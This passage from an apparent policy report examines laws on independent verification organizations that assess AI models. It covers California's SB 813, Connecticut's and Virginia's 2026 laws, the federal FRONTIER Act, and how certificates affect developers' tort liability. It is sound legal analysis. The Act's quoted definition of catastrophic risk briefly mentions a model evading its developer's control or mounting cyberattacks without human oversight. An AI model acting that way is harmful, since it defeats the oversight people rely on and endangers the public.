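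The other is cost, since the bill was stuck in the Senate Appropriations Committee, which reviews what bills would cost the state. In 2025 the committee had identified two expenses. The Department of Justice would need money to designate MROs, though the committee could not estimate how much. The committee also thought the presumption might lead to more lawsuits and more complicated ones, even though it favors defendants, at about $10,500 in staff costs for each day in court. The January amendments dealt with both expenses by removing the presumption and taking the designation of certifiers away from the attorney general. On January 22 the committee passed the bill 5 to 2.

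The cost explanation fits the sequence of events well, but there is no sign that the committee recalculated the costs. The Senate's January floor analysis repeats the 2025 estimate, including the cost of designating MROs and the effect of the presumption, even though the bill no longer included either provision.

McNerney did not win over the bill's critics at first. The January analysis lists all seven of the 2025 opponents and two new ones, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Abundance Institute. TechNet now complained that the framework "lacks clear incentives". This was fair, because a developer would go through an examination and gain no advantage in court. The Judiciary Committee had suggested in 2025 that the trust of customers and government buyers could be enough incentive. The full Senate passed the bill 31 to 7 on January 27.

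### The commission that California never created

The January text renamed the certifiers IVOs and put a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission in charge of them. The governor would appoint most of its members. Members could not work for an AI developer or own shares in one except through a fund, and for a year after leaving they could not take a job with an IVO. The commission would designate IVOs for three-year terms, compare their standards and advise state agencies buying AI. Each IVO still had to submit a plan, which now had to define an acceptable level of risk and set measurable targets. The scheme was close to the one in Minnesota's bill but lacked the presumption.

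The commission was overhauled in June, after the bill reached the Assembly. Its seven members would now write the standards themselves, in two tiers. An AI system would meet the minimum compliance standard if it satisfied the requirements of California law, and the advanced safety standard if it went substantially beyond them. Ordinary auditors could check the first, while IVOs, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called "super-auditors", would specialize in the second. Two seats would go to people from AI businesses, although the January text had barred anyone employed by a developer.

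Under the June text, a government commission would write most of the technical standards, though outside experts could propose advanced standards to it. This was a major departure from the designs behind the bill, all of which leave the technical standards to competing certifiers. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven-member commission could know enough to judge standards for health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI.

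The Assembly committee approved the bill on July 1 by 11 votes to 2, again with amendments. Encode had asked for the Legislature to choose some of the commissioners, and McNerney agreed to give the Assembly speaker and the Senate Rules Committee one appointment each. The committee's amendments also added the sentence about lawsuits that is now in the law. The analysis attributes that sentence to "stakeholder feedback" without naming the stakeholders.

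Cost came up again in August. The Assembly Appropriations Committee expected the commission to need outside AI experts, new staff, office space and a formal rulemaking process, probably at an ongoing cost of tens of millions of dollars. The committee still passed the bill on August 13, by 11 votes to 3. On August 24, McNerney removed the commission and both tiers of standards, and gave a shorter list of tasks to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency. The change was most likely meant to save money, though the amendments do not give a reason.

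The Assembly voted 54 to 18 to suspend a procedural rule and took the bill out of committee the same day. On August 26 it adopted a final set of amendments, including one that lets IVOs accept payment from the companies they assess. The Assembly passed the bill 67 to 6 on August 30, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes that night with no votes against.

Published vote counts for that night differ. McNerney's announcement, *Legislature Approves McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, gives 53 to 4 in the Assembly and 37 to 0 in the Senate, while LegiScan's roll calls show 67 to 6 and 39 to 0. Members probably added their votes after the first count.

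By then the only opponent still listed was the Business Software Alliance (BSA). Anthropic, Encode and Fathom supported the bill. In January the Senate's analysis had named Fathom as the bill's source, but the final floor analysis names McNerney as the source and lists Fathom only as a supporter. The change may be a formality, but it would also make sense, because little of Fathom's model remained in the bill.

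### What the signed act does

Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, and it became Chapter 179 of that year's statutes. Some summaries still describe the abandoned commission, including one that GovBuddy prints directly above the final text.

The act mostly tells the Government Operations Agency to prepare for IVO applications. By January 1, 2028, the agency must decide what an organization has to submit to apply. The application must include the organization's qualifications and the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must also develop criteria for choosing among applicants. At a minimum, it must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system and identify suitable measures for doing so, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest, and is independent of the companies it assesses.

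The third task is to develop procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. These must take account of:

- failures to follow appropriate standards;
- material misrepresentations in applications, audit reports or required disclosures;
- conflicts of interest that impair independence;
- poor documentation;
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence;
- lapses in cybersecurity.

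The act does not mention two of the 2025 grounds for removal: obsolete methods, and harm caused by a model that the organization had examined. The agency could perhaps treat either as a sign of incompetence, but nothing requires it to.

The agency must convene working groups to help identify standards and develop the criteria. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and the agency must report the groups' findings to the Legislature. The agency should also follow existing auditing standards where practicable, and accept audits that companies have already commissioned for similar purposes if those audits meet the requirements.

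An IVO must report every year to the agency and the Legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report must summarize its standards and methods and describe any changes to the information in its application, along with any changes to its governance or funding that bear on its independence. It need not include what the IVO found. The 2025 bill would also have required an MRO's annual report to cover what AI models could do, the combined results of its assessments, and whether developers had made the corrections it ordered.

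The act does not require developers to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to build, release or operate an AI system in California. The agency must state prominently on its website that publishing its criteria is not a recommendation or endorsement of any AI system. Failing to comply with a standard under the act does not by itself make a company liable.

The act's only benefit to developers in court comes from a provision kept from the July version. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". In the hospital's case against Larch, Larch could tell the jury about its audit, the hospital could answer that the audit missed the weakness the criminals used, and the jury would decide how much the audit mattered. The Consumer Attorneys said in 2025 that courts could do roughly this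 without a new law. The provision does not require an IVO to carry out the audit, so a developer might get the same benefit from an ordinary auditor who followed an identified standard. BSA objected that the act never defines an "identified" standard.

The act omits several important provisions. The 2025 bill required the attorney general to designate at least one MRO, but the act sets no minimum number, no date for the first designation, and no limit on how long a designation lasts. It also provides no money for the agency's work and, unlike earlier versions, does not authorize charging certifiers fees.

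### How AB 1405 fits in

Newsom signed a companion bill, Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405), on the same day. CIO Dive reported that it creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Its author was Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic Assemblymember who chaired the privacy committee that heard SB 813. She and McNerney announced in *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification* that they were amending the two bills to work together. For part of the summer, SB 813 was written to take effect only if AB 1405 also became law, but August amendments removed that condition.

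The two laws divide the field roughly by type of work. AB 1405 covers AI auditors in general, while SB 813 lets the state pick out those with special expertise in assessing risk. Anthropic's letter of support makes a sharper distinction, describing audits as checks on the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, and IVOs as experts who can test advanced models directly and judge whether the models might cause a catastrophe.

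SB 813 defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who audits the controls needed for compliance. But the bill also says that an IVO need not conduct compliance audits to register with the agency. It may therefore be unclear whether a group that only tests models, as METR and Apollo Research do for developers, counts as an auditor. The exemption suggests that the Legislature wanted such groups to be eligible, and the agency will presumably read the definition that way.

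Neither SB 813 nor the registry requires developers to use an approved examiner. The Assembly privacy committee explained why California should approve examiners before creating a general duty to use them. The legislature had removed audit requirements from SB 53 and a 2025 law on companion chatbots before passing either, and by July 2026 no such requirement had become law in California. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit AI, by what standards, and how to hold auditors accountable.

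Its main evidence was a letter in which the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations described the AI auditing field as "virtually non-existent". The letter opposed AB 1405, the bill that would help build that field. Some of the industry's resistance may therefore be to outside audits themselves, and a registry will not remove that resistance.

BSA argued in its August letter that policymakers should work out whether and where independent verification is necessary before building a system to govern the organizations that do it. It also feared that companies would feel they needed a state-designated IVO even where another check would suit them better. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who was more favorable, told CIO Dive that the two laws were a first step toward a system with "more required or expected audits". Both sides seem to agree that voluntary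 examination may not stay entirely voluntary, but they disagree about whether that is good.

### Since the signing

SB 813 takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to McNerney's office in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. As of early December 2026, the Government Operations Agency has no duties under the act. The agency can prepare, but it cannot yet designate an IVO, and no developer can yet cite an audit under the act in court.

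OpenAI welcomed the two laws as a step in the right direction but said it would prefer Congress to require independent technical assessments nationwide. Newsom also urged the federal government to act. In California, the agency will have one year after the act takes effect to finish its criteria and procedures. If it uses the full year and designates its first IVO soon afterward, the Legislature will receive the first annual report in 2029 at the earliest.

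## Connecticut, Virginia and the federal FRONTIER Act

Connecticut and Virginia also passed laws on certifiers in 2026, and a bill in Congress would go further than any state by requiring the largest developers to hire one. None of these measures has produced a licensed certifier yet. Virginia's law only orders a study, Connecticut's takes effect in October 2027, and Congress has not passed the federal bill.

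### Connecticut's pilot program

Connecticut's program is a single section of a long consumer protection act, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026). The state's Department of Consumer Protection will run a pilot to find out how well certifiers work, and may approve up to five of them, which the act calls IVOs. The section takes effect on October 1, 2027, so the department has not approved anyone yet. The pilot ends on March 31, 2031. The department must run it "within available appropriations", which means the section includes no money of its own.

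The legislature first put a similar pilot in another bill, SB 5, and then replaced it. The earlier version would have used certifiers to ensure compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026). The enacted version gives them the harder job of judging AI models against best practices for preventing injury, property damage, privacy harms and other harms.

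Connecticut requires an applicant to file much the same plan as Quill would in Minnesota. Where appropriate, the applicant must also explain how its methods fit with guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (a federal agency) and the International Organization for Standardization. TechNet had asked California to work through such standards bodies.

Participation is voluntary. If a private party sues a participating developer over an injury or property damage that its model caused, the developer can offer its verification as evidence, provided the state approved the IVO to verify that particular risk. The developer cannot use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency. It also cannot use it if it behaved recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction that the IVO required.

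Under the pilot, an IVO may verify a model against privacy harms, but the developer can use the result only in cases about personal injury or property damage. A developer would therefore need another reason to seek a privacy certificate, such as gaining its customers' trust.

Each IVO must reassess a model when the developer makes a material change to it, and suspend the verification if necessary. Under the act, these include changes to the training data, to where the model runs, and to what it is for. If Larch started selling its software-writing model as a tool for hospital triage, Quill would have to reassess it even if Larch had not altered the model itself.

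The department must evaluate the pilot by December 31, 2028, in consultation with the Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy at the University of Connecticut, and recommend legislation. The institute designs the evaluation. It may consider whether the program met its targets for preventing harm, how many companies took part, and how the pilot affected innovation and economic growth. It must report to the legislature by January 31, 2029.

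The evaluators will have at most 15 months of experience to study, and probably much less, since the department has to choose IVOs and the IVOs have to find customers. They should be able to report whether anyone applied and how developers reacted, but they probably won't learn whether verification makes models safer. Serious injuries are rare, and IVOs will have verified few models by then. Careful developers are also more likely than careless ones to volunteer, so a good record among verified models might only reflect which developers chose to take part.

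The evaluation must also survey similar measures in other states and recommend legislation on reciprocity where it would be useful. With reciprocity, a developer verified by an IVO in one state could presumably rely on the result in another. This would be a small domestic version of the international market that Hadfield and Clark hope for. Reciprocity requires a second state with certifiers, and California is currently the most likely candidate.

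### Virginia's study and Ohio's bill

Virginia first considered something stronger than a pilot. An earlier text before the Virginia General Assembly (2026) would have had the state's information technology agency license IVOs to assess AI models and applications. *SB 384* (Virginia General Assembly, 2026) instead requires the Joint Commission on Technology and Science, a legislative body, to study whether a framework for IVOs is feasible and what effect it would have.

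The commission must study the risks from AI models used in Virginia, whether anyone can measure those risks, what standards developers already follow, how other states assess AI, and what a framework would cost. If it recommends a framework, it must also consider a licensing scheme and whether the information technology agency or another state agency could run it. Its report was due on November 1, 2026, to the chairs of four legislative committees. The law creates no certifiers and the commission cannot create any, so licensing in Virginia would need another act.

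The state budget allots $25,000 to the work, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). That might pay for a review of existing research and interviews with officials elsewhere, but it would hardly cover testing a certifier's methods on a real model.

When Governor Abigail Spanberger signed the law in April, Fathom (2026) called Virginia the first state to advance the IVO framework through legislation. It cited the votes of 84 to 14 and 40 to 0 as a sign of growing consensus. The margins are weak evidence of support for licensing, because a legislator who doubted the idea could still vote to study it.

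Ohio's House Bill 628 would do more than either law because it would give verified developers a rebuttable presumption. The bill will lapse unless the legislature passes it before the two-year session ends on December 31, 2026.

### How Congress narrowed its plan

Congress's version began as a much broader proposal. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act to gather comments before introducing a bill (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). The draft would have written existing federal AI programs into law and allowed the federal government to override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). Ball's 2025 draft statute had proposed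 a pause of the same length. One safety group complained that the new draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

Seven weeks later, on July 23, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists five original cosponsors, including Trahan and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the June draft. The bill covers only frontier models and catastrophic risks. It drops the three-year limit on overriding state laws but narrows the override to three subjects.

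The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The hospital attack in the Larch example would probably not qualify unless it killed or seriously injured more than 50 people.

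### Three tiers of developers

The bill's duties grow with the size of the company. Revenue and spending include those of the company's affiliates, over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents to the government within 72 hours |
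| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the government; report on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a licensed IVO for continuing assessment |

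Each company also has the duties of the tiers below its own. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules and license the IVOs.

The yearly audit checks compliance, as in Illinois. An outside auditor determines whether the developer has substantially complied with its own framework and examines its internal controls. The auditor must be competent and must have worked with experts in frontier model safety, but it does not need a federal license. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

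An IVO assesses whether the framework itself is adequate, how the company is governed, and how it monitors and responds to risks. The bill's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which depends on weighing a model's benefits against its catastrophic risks. The assessment also covers models that the company uses only internally. In this respect the bill resembles Ball's design, which certifies companies, more than Minnesota's or Connecticut's, which verify models.

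### From an assessment to an emergency order

An IVO must report at least every six months, and more often if it judges that the risks are changing quickly. Suppose Larch is now a very large developer and has retained Quill. On March 1, Quill finishes a report in which it finds that Larch's monitoring would miss some attempts to use its model in a large cyberattack. Quill sends the report to Larch and the Under Secretary at the same time, so Larch cannot ask Quill to soften it first.

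Larch has 14 days to tell Quill in writing what it has done or will do about the problem. Quill then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is adequate. By March 31, Larch must send the Under Secretary its own report, including Quill's opinion, and publish a summary of the findings with a redacted copy of the assessment.

If Quill concludes in April that new information invalidates its earlier findings, it must file a supplemental report within seven days. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce Quill's results or to check a correction. If Quill determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

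The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it with a new finding. Violating an order can cost a company $10 million a day, and willful violators can face up to ten years in prison. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. This would benefit developers by letting them know in advance how such a restriction could be imposed and how to challenge it.

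Between routine reports and emergencies, the IVO has limited power. It issues assessments, but the bill does not require a favorable one before a developer releases a model. If Quill recommends a correction and Larch truthfully replies that it will not make it, Larch has not clearly broken the law. The bill penalizes a developer for failing to hire an IVO, give it access, respond to it or publish its findings, but does not directly penalize not following its advice. The Under Secretary's rules must cover when corrective action is mandatory, so they might close this gap. If they do not, Larch's main risk in refusing would be the publication of a bad report.

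### Penalties in place of legal protection

In the designs by Ball and Fathom, developers submit to certifiers to get a better position in court. The FRONTIER Act gives them no safe harbor, affirmative defense or presumption. A very large developer must hire an IVO and can owe up to $1 million for each violation, with each day counting as a new one. The federal attorney general can sue to collect, as can state attorneys general who opt in to receive the reports.

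One violation that lasted a year could cost a company $365 million. A company that barely qualifies for the top tier earns about $1.7 billion a year, so it would lose more than a fifth of its annual revenue. A company with many times that revenue might find the fine easier to bear, but a court could also order it to comply.

People injured by a frontier model would keep the claims they have today, because laws that apply to everyone, such as negligence law, would remain in force. A plaintiff might find useful evidence in a published assessment. The developer could also cite a favorable assessment under the usual rules of evidence, but the bill doesn't guarantee it any benefit for having one.

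A mandatory scheme also has to overcome the scarcity of certifiers that led Hadfield to accept a voluntary one. Under the bill, very large developers have a year to retain an IVO, starting when the Under Secretary licenses the first one with capacity to take on a client. If no applicant ever qualifies for a license, the duty never begins. If only one qualifies in that first year, every very large developer may need to hire the same firm. The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress each year on how many IVOs have licenses, whether they can meet demand, and how independent they are from the industry.

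### The certifier's own immunity

The FRONTIER Act gives IVOs a strong liability shield. If an IVO had a license when it assessed a model, nobody could sue it over a catastrophe the model later caused, unless the IVO's willful misconduct caused someone's death or serious physical injury. In that case, only the victim or the victim's representative could sue, in federal court.

The exception is narrow. The plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence, which is more than civil plaintiffs normally need, and usually could not demand documents from the IVO until the court had ruled on a motion to dismiss. An IVO that had met its legal obligations could not be held to have committed willful misconduct. The bill borrows its definition of willful misconduct from the federal law that protects makers of vaccines and other products used in a pandemic. Owners of destroyed property would have no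 claim against the IVO, even for willful misconduct.

One reasonable argument for some protection is that a catastrophe could cause billions of dollars in damage, and few testing organizations could survive even one lawsuit on that scale. Without protection, they might refuse to apply for licenses, or charge so much that the fee mostly covered insurance. But ordinary carelessness is the failure one would most expect from an assessor, and injured people could not sue over it. The bill also forbids IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting anything in their reports but sets no fine for doing so. The main thing keeping IVOs careful would be the Under Secretary's power to revoke their licenses. The section-by-section summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the prohibition and the fines for developers but omits the immunity.

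### Models below the threshold

Every duty in the bill depends on the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but computation is an imperfect measure of how dangerous a model is. The bill counts later fine-tuning as well as the training run, so a developer could not stay under the threshold just by moving computation to a later stage. However, as algorithms improve, developers can get the same capability from less computation, so a model below the threshold, and therefore outside the bill, may come to match an older one above it.

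A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, one model above the threshold. But the bill's main duties apply to frontier models, so the company could release another model below the threshold without publishing the report required for a new frontier model or covering it in its safety framework. The Secretary's emergency power would not apply to that model either. A developer that kept all its models below the threshold would have no duties under the bill, no matter how much it spent.

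The Under Secretary could not fix this, because the bill allows that official only to raise the threshold. It tells the official to set the threshold at the level that best captures dangerous models, taking account of improvements in algorithms, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Ball had warned that thresholds of this kind would eventually cover ordinary models from smaller firms. The power to raise the threshold addresses that worry, but not the risk of missing a dangerous model that took less computation to train. Congress would have to amend the act, or replace the threshold with one based on spending or on what a model can do.

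### Which state laws would give way

The bill would prevent states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification of how developers handle those risks, and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which contains the audit requirement. States could still protect minors, regulate the businesses that use AI, and set rules for their own purchases.

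The voluntary schemes would probably survive because the clause restricts only obligations, and neither Connecticut's pilot nor California's SB 813 obliges developers to hire an IVO. Illinois's compulsory audit is much less likely to survive. Supporters of the Illinois law could argue that its duties are no longer "new" once it has taken effect, but the federal bill's sponsors plainly intend to displace it.

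Supporters of a national rule do not want each state to require different documents. A catastrophe would affect more than one state, and one thorough assessment is probably more useful than several overlapping ones. OpenAI has asked for a nationwide requirement, and Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation supports the FRONTIER Act.

The case against the FRONTIER Act rests largely on what states have already done. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* credits state legislatures with the groundwork for outside audits of frontier models. A federal law has to be at least as good as the state work it overrides, and the Act has two weaknesses by that standard.

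The first is timing, because the clause would take effect on enactment, while large developers would have a year from then to publish a framework and get their first audit. California's existing duty to publish a framework could therefore lapse months before the federal duty began. The IVO assessments would come even later.

It is also unclear whether a state could regulate frontier models below the federal threshold. The clause refers to "an AI model" of any size, which suggests that it could not. But the bill's definition of catastrophic risk mentions only frontier models, so a state could argue that rules for smaller models are outside the clause. If the courts disagreed, nobody could require outside assessment of such a model for catastrophic risk until Congress acted again.

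### Compulsory or voluntary

Fathom believes verification should be mandatory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harms. This would mean a federal duty like the one in the FRONTIER Act alongside state programs like Connecticut's.

The case for this division is fairly strong. Fear of lawsuits can lead developers to seek certification for ordinary harms, but it is a weak incentive when the harm is a catastrophe they could never fully pay for. The developers that most need an outside check are also the least likely to volunteer for one.

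Mandatory certification is also more practical for catastrophic risks than for ordinary harms. Franklin says the bill focuses on a "handful of companies", and a few certifiers could serve them. Ordinary harms can come from thousands of AI products in medicine, finance, education and other fields. Certifying each one would take far more certifiers than anyone expects to exist soon, and the requirement would heavily burden small firms.

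An advantage of voluntary programs is that developers can refuse to pay for tests they think are worthless. A legal mandate would make them buy an assessment whether or not it was any good. Experts still disagree about how to assess frontier models, so Congress could end up requiring expensive reports that create false confidence. Starting with volunteers would reveal some of these problems at lower cost, but it would reveal little about how certifiers deal with unwilling companies.

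On balance, mandatory assessment seems better for the largest developers, mainly because a voluntary system lets them decide whether anyone checks for the worst outcomes. The FRONTIER Act's delayed start also helps by giving the first certifiers time to prepare. How much the requirement would accomplish depends on the quality of their assessments, which no law has yet tested.

### Where the bill stands

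House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act also competes for attention with many other bills, as members of both chambers had introduced dozens to regulate or promote AI by that month (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

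The FRONTIER Act will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless the House and Senate pass it first. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will control the next Congress. Supporters could reintroduce the bill, which had sponsors from both parties, but it would have to go through committee again and would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

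## How much legal protection a certificate gives

The FRONTIER Act doesn't need to reward certification with legal protection because it requires the largest developers to hire a certifier. A voluntary scheme has to give developers a reason to join, usually a better position in court. The value of that protection depends on what an injured person would still have to prove and which claims it doesn't cover.

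### The hospital's lawsuit under each rule

Suppose again that criminals use Larch's certified model to attack a hospital, and the hospital sues Larch for negligence. Without a state law on certificates, the hospital would have to prove negligence under the ordinary rules.

Larch would have a decent argument even then, because somebody else committed the crime. According to Lawfare's essay on tort law, courts now tend to excuse a defendant for a third party's misuse only if the misuse was unforeseeable. Developers publicly warn that criminals may misuse their models, so Larch would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the misuse. But courts apply foreseeability flexibly, and some have shielded gun makers even from lawsuits over foreseeable misuse. Depending on the state, Larch might win quickly or have to face a jury.

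Under Ball's safe harbor, Larch would show the judge its certificate and ask for a dismissal. The hospital could no longer win by proving ordinary carelessness. It would have to show that Larch had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, for instance by producing messages in which managers discussed the weakness and agreed to hide it from Quill. Few plaintiffs have such evidence when they file a case. If the judge dismissed the case early, the hospital would never get to demand Larch's internal documents.

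The first version of California's SB 813 would have protected Larch better than Ball's safe harbor, even though it offered an affirmative defense, which sounds weaker because Larch has to prove the facts behind it. The certificate alone would have been enough proof, and only intentional misconduct would have defeated the defense. The strength of the protection depends more on its exceptions than on whether it is called a safe harbor or an affirmative defense.

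The California defense covered accidents as well as misuse. *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that version, quotes three advocacy groups who imagined an armed AI drone accidentally bringing down a passenger plane. The drone's developer would have escaped liability unless it had intended the crash. Ball's safe harbor would not apply to that crash because no customer misused the drone and his proposal excludes drones.

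The hospital might try to overcome the rebuttable presumption in SB 813's second version by calling an expert to testify that other developers' models refuse to write this kind of attack code. If the judge accepted that the testimony contradicted the presumption, the case would continue much like any other negligence case, and the hospital would still have to persuade the jury. The presumption would therefore mostly eliminate weak cases. A legislature could strengthen it by requiring clear and convincing evidence to overcome it.

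A presumption of care does not help a defendant under strict liability, where it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Some strict liability rules apply to makers of products. Courts have mostly declined to treat software as a product, but Lawfare's essay warns that some states' courts may decide otherwise for AI. Ball's safe harbor would still protect Larch in such a case, since it covers every kind of tort claim over misuse.

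As enacted, SB 813 gives Larch little more than some confidence that the judge will let the jury hear about its audit. The final text on GovBuddy is broader than the second version in that it covers lawsuits over the use or modification of an AI system, not only those against its developer. It also does not limit use of the evidence to defendants. If the audit had found a weakness that Larch then ignored, the hospital could probably show the audit to the jury.

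Every version preserves some claims. The hospital could always sue the criminals, though they may be hard to find and unable to pay. Ball would also preserve claims under statutes. California's affirmative defense did less to preserve them. The Judiciary Committee concluded that if a certified chatbot encouraged a user to commit suicide, the defense would restrict the family's claim even under SB 243, a pending bill that would have given such families a right to sue.

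### What the protection is worth to a developer

This hypothetical example illustrates how much the choice of rule affects a developer's decision. Suppose Larch faces a 2% chance each year of a $1 billion claim and has a 50% chance of losing it. Its expected cost is 2% × 50% × $1 billion, or $10 million a year. A certificate from Quill costs $4 million a year and lowers Larch's chance of losing by an amount that depends on the rule.

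| Rule (illustrative figures) | Chance of losing | Expected cost per year | Saving | Saving after paying for the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate | 50% | $10 million | None | None |
| Safe harbor | 5% | $1 million | $9 million | $5 million |
| Rebuttable presumption | 35% | $7 million | $3 million | Loss of $1 million |
| Admissible evidence | 45% | $9 million | $1 million | Loss of $3 million |

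An affirmative defense like California's would give developers close to the same protection as the safe harbor. On these figures, a developer that cares only about lawsuits would buy the certificate to get a safe harbor or a broad affirmative defense, but not for weaker protection.

If the yearly chance of a claim were 6%, every saving would triple and the presumption would be worth buying too. A poorer company would gain less. If Larch had only $200 million, it could not lose more than that, and even a safe harbor would save it just $1.8 million a year. Small developers might therefore stay out of a scheme that suits large ones. The table also omits legal fees, which probably widen the gap between the rules, because a safe harbor can end a case early while the two weaker rules usually leave Larch paying for lawyers and expert witnesses.

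Ball suggests a variant in which the protection weakens as the damage grows. The safe harbor would apply only to incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage or a certain number of deaths. Above the threshold, the developer would have a rebuttable presumption or no protection. Larch's $1 billion claim exceeds the threshold, so its certificate would save it $3 million at most and would no longer pay for itself. Ball also considers replacing the safe harbor with a presumption against all tort claims, including those over a developer's own mistakes. He admits that some companies would probably decline this offer.

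The threshold would keep developers worried about the worst outcomes, but it would treat similar victims very differently. A hospital that lost $5 million could sue over Larch's carelessness if the attack caused $600 million in total damage, but not if the attack was small. Plaintiffs and developers would also fight over how to count the damage from an incident, especially when the total was near $500 million.

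### Other reasons to certify

A developer may want a certificate even if it gives little legal protection, because customers and government buyers may trust it. In the example, the evidence rule leaves Larch $3 million short, but one government contract that required certification might be worth more than that.

A certificate might also save a developer money on insurance. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes research on nuclear operators in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough records of safety management can reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to get. Whether this would work for AI is less certain. When Lawfare published its essay in 2024, there was no clear public record of whether frontier developers had liability insurance. The essay adds that insurers may be worse at monitoring their clients than people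 often assume, and may find the largest AI risks impossible to price.

These rewards also protect some victims better than others. A bank that buys Larch's model cares whether the model leaks its data, and may insist on a certificate that covers leaks. It has much less reason to care whether criminals use the same model to attack a hospital. Lawsuits are one of the few ways people who aren't a developer's customers can affect its costs, so customer trust can only partly replace them.

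### Ball's case for a shield

Ball objects to making developers liable for what their customers do, not to tort law in general, which he thinks handles most harms from the use of AI reasonably well.

He compares frontier models to platform technologies such as telephone networks, railroads and electricity. Fraud victims cannot sue the phone company for carrying the calls, though a power company can be liable if its badly maintained line starts a fire. Platform technologies have so many uses, he argues, that holding their providers liable for misuse would come close to holding them liable for all of civilization's wrongs. He thinks intelligence is an extreme case because almost every human act depends on it, so a court could call almost any misuse of it foreseeable.

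The comparison has some force, but a developer has more control than a phone company because it can train a model to refuse to write attack code and can watch for customers who keep asking. Kierans and colleagues prefer a comparison with nuclear power, where operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if their own security was inadequate. Even if the harm was foreseeable, the hospital would have to prove that Larch's precautions were unreasonable to win a negligence claim, so a careful developer would not owe damages for everything its customers did. Ball himself notes that many platform industries are among the most heavily regulated in the country, so their example supports a shield for AI only if certifiers are fairly strict.

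Ball's argument works better for developers that let anyone download their models. These developers cannot monitor what people do with the copies, and users can often remove the safeguards. He points out that a developer can always take stronger precautions with a model it keeps on its own computers. A plaintiff could use this to argue that any open release was careless, whatever its developer had done. Courts could respond by judging open developers against one another, but no developer can be sure they will.

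#### Juries and remote risks

Ball also worries that judges and juries with no special expertise would write the first important standards for frontier AI, on subjects determined by which cases happened to reach them. He fears that one bad ruling could delay the American industry for months during its competition with China. He adds that juries award very different sums for similar injuries, and that uncertainty about liability left many businesses unable to afford insurance in the 1980s. Plaintiffs also tend to sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If the agent did harm, he writes, Anthropic would be by far the easiest target, regardless of its share of the blame.

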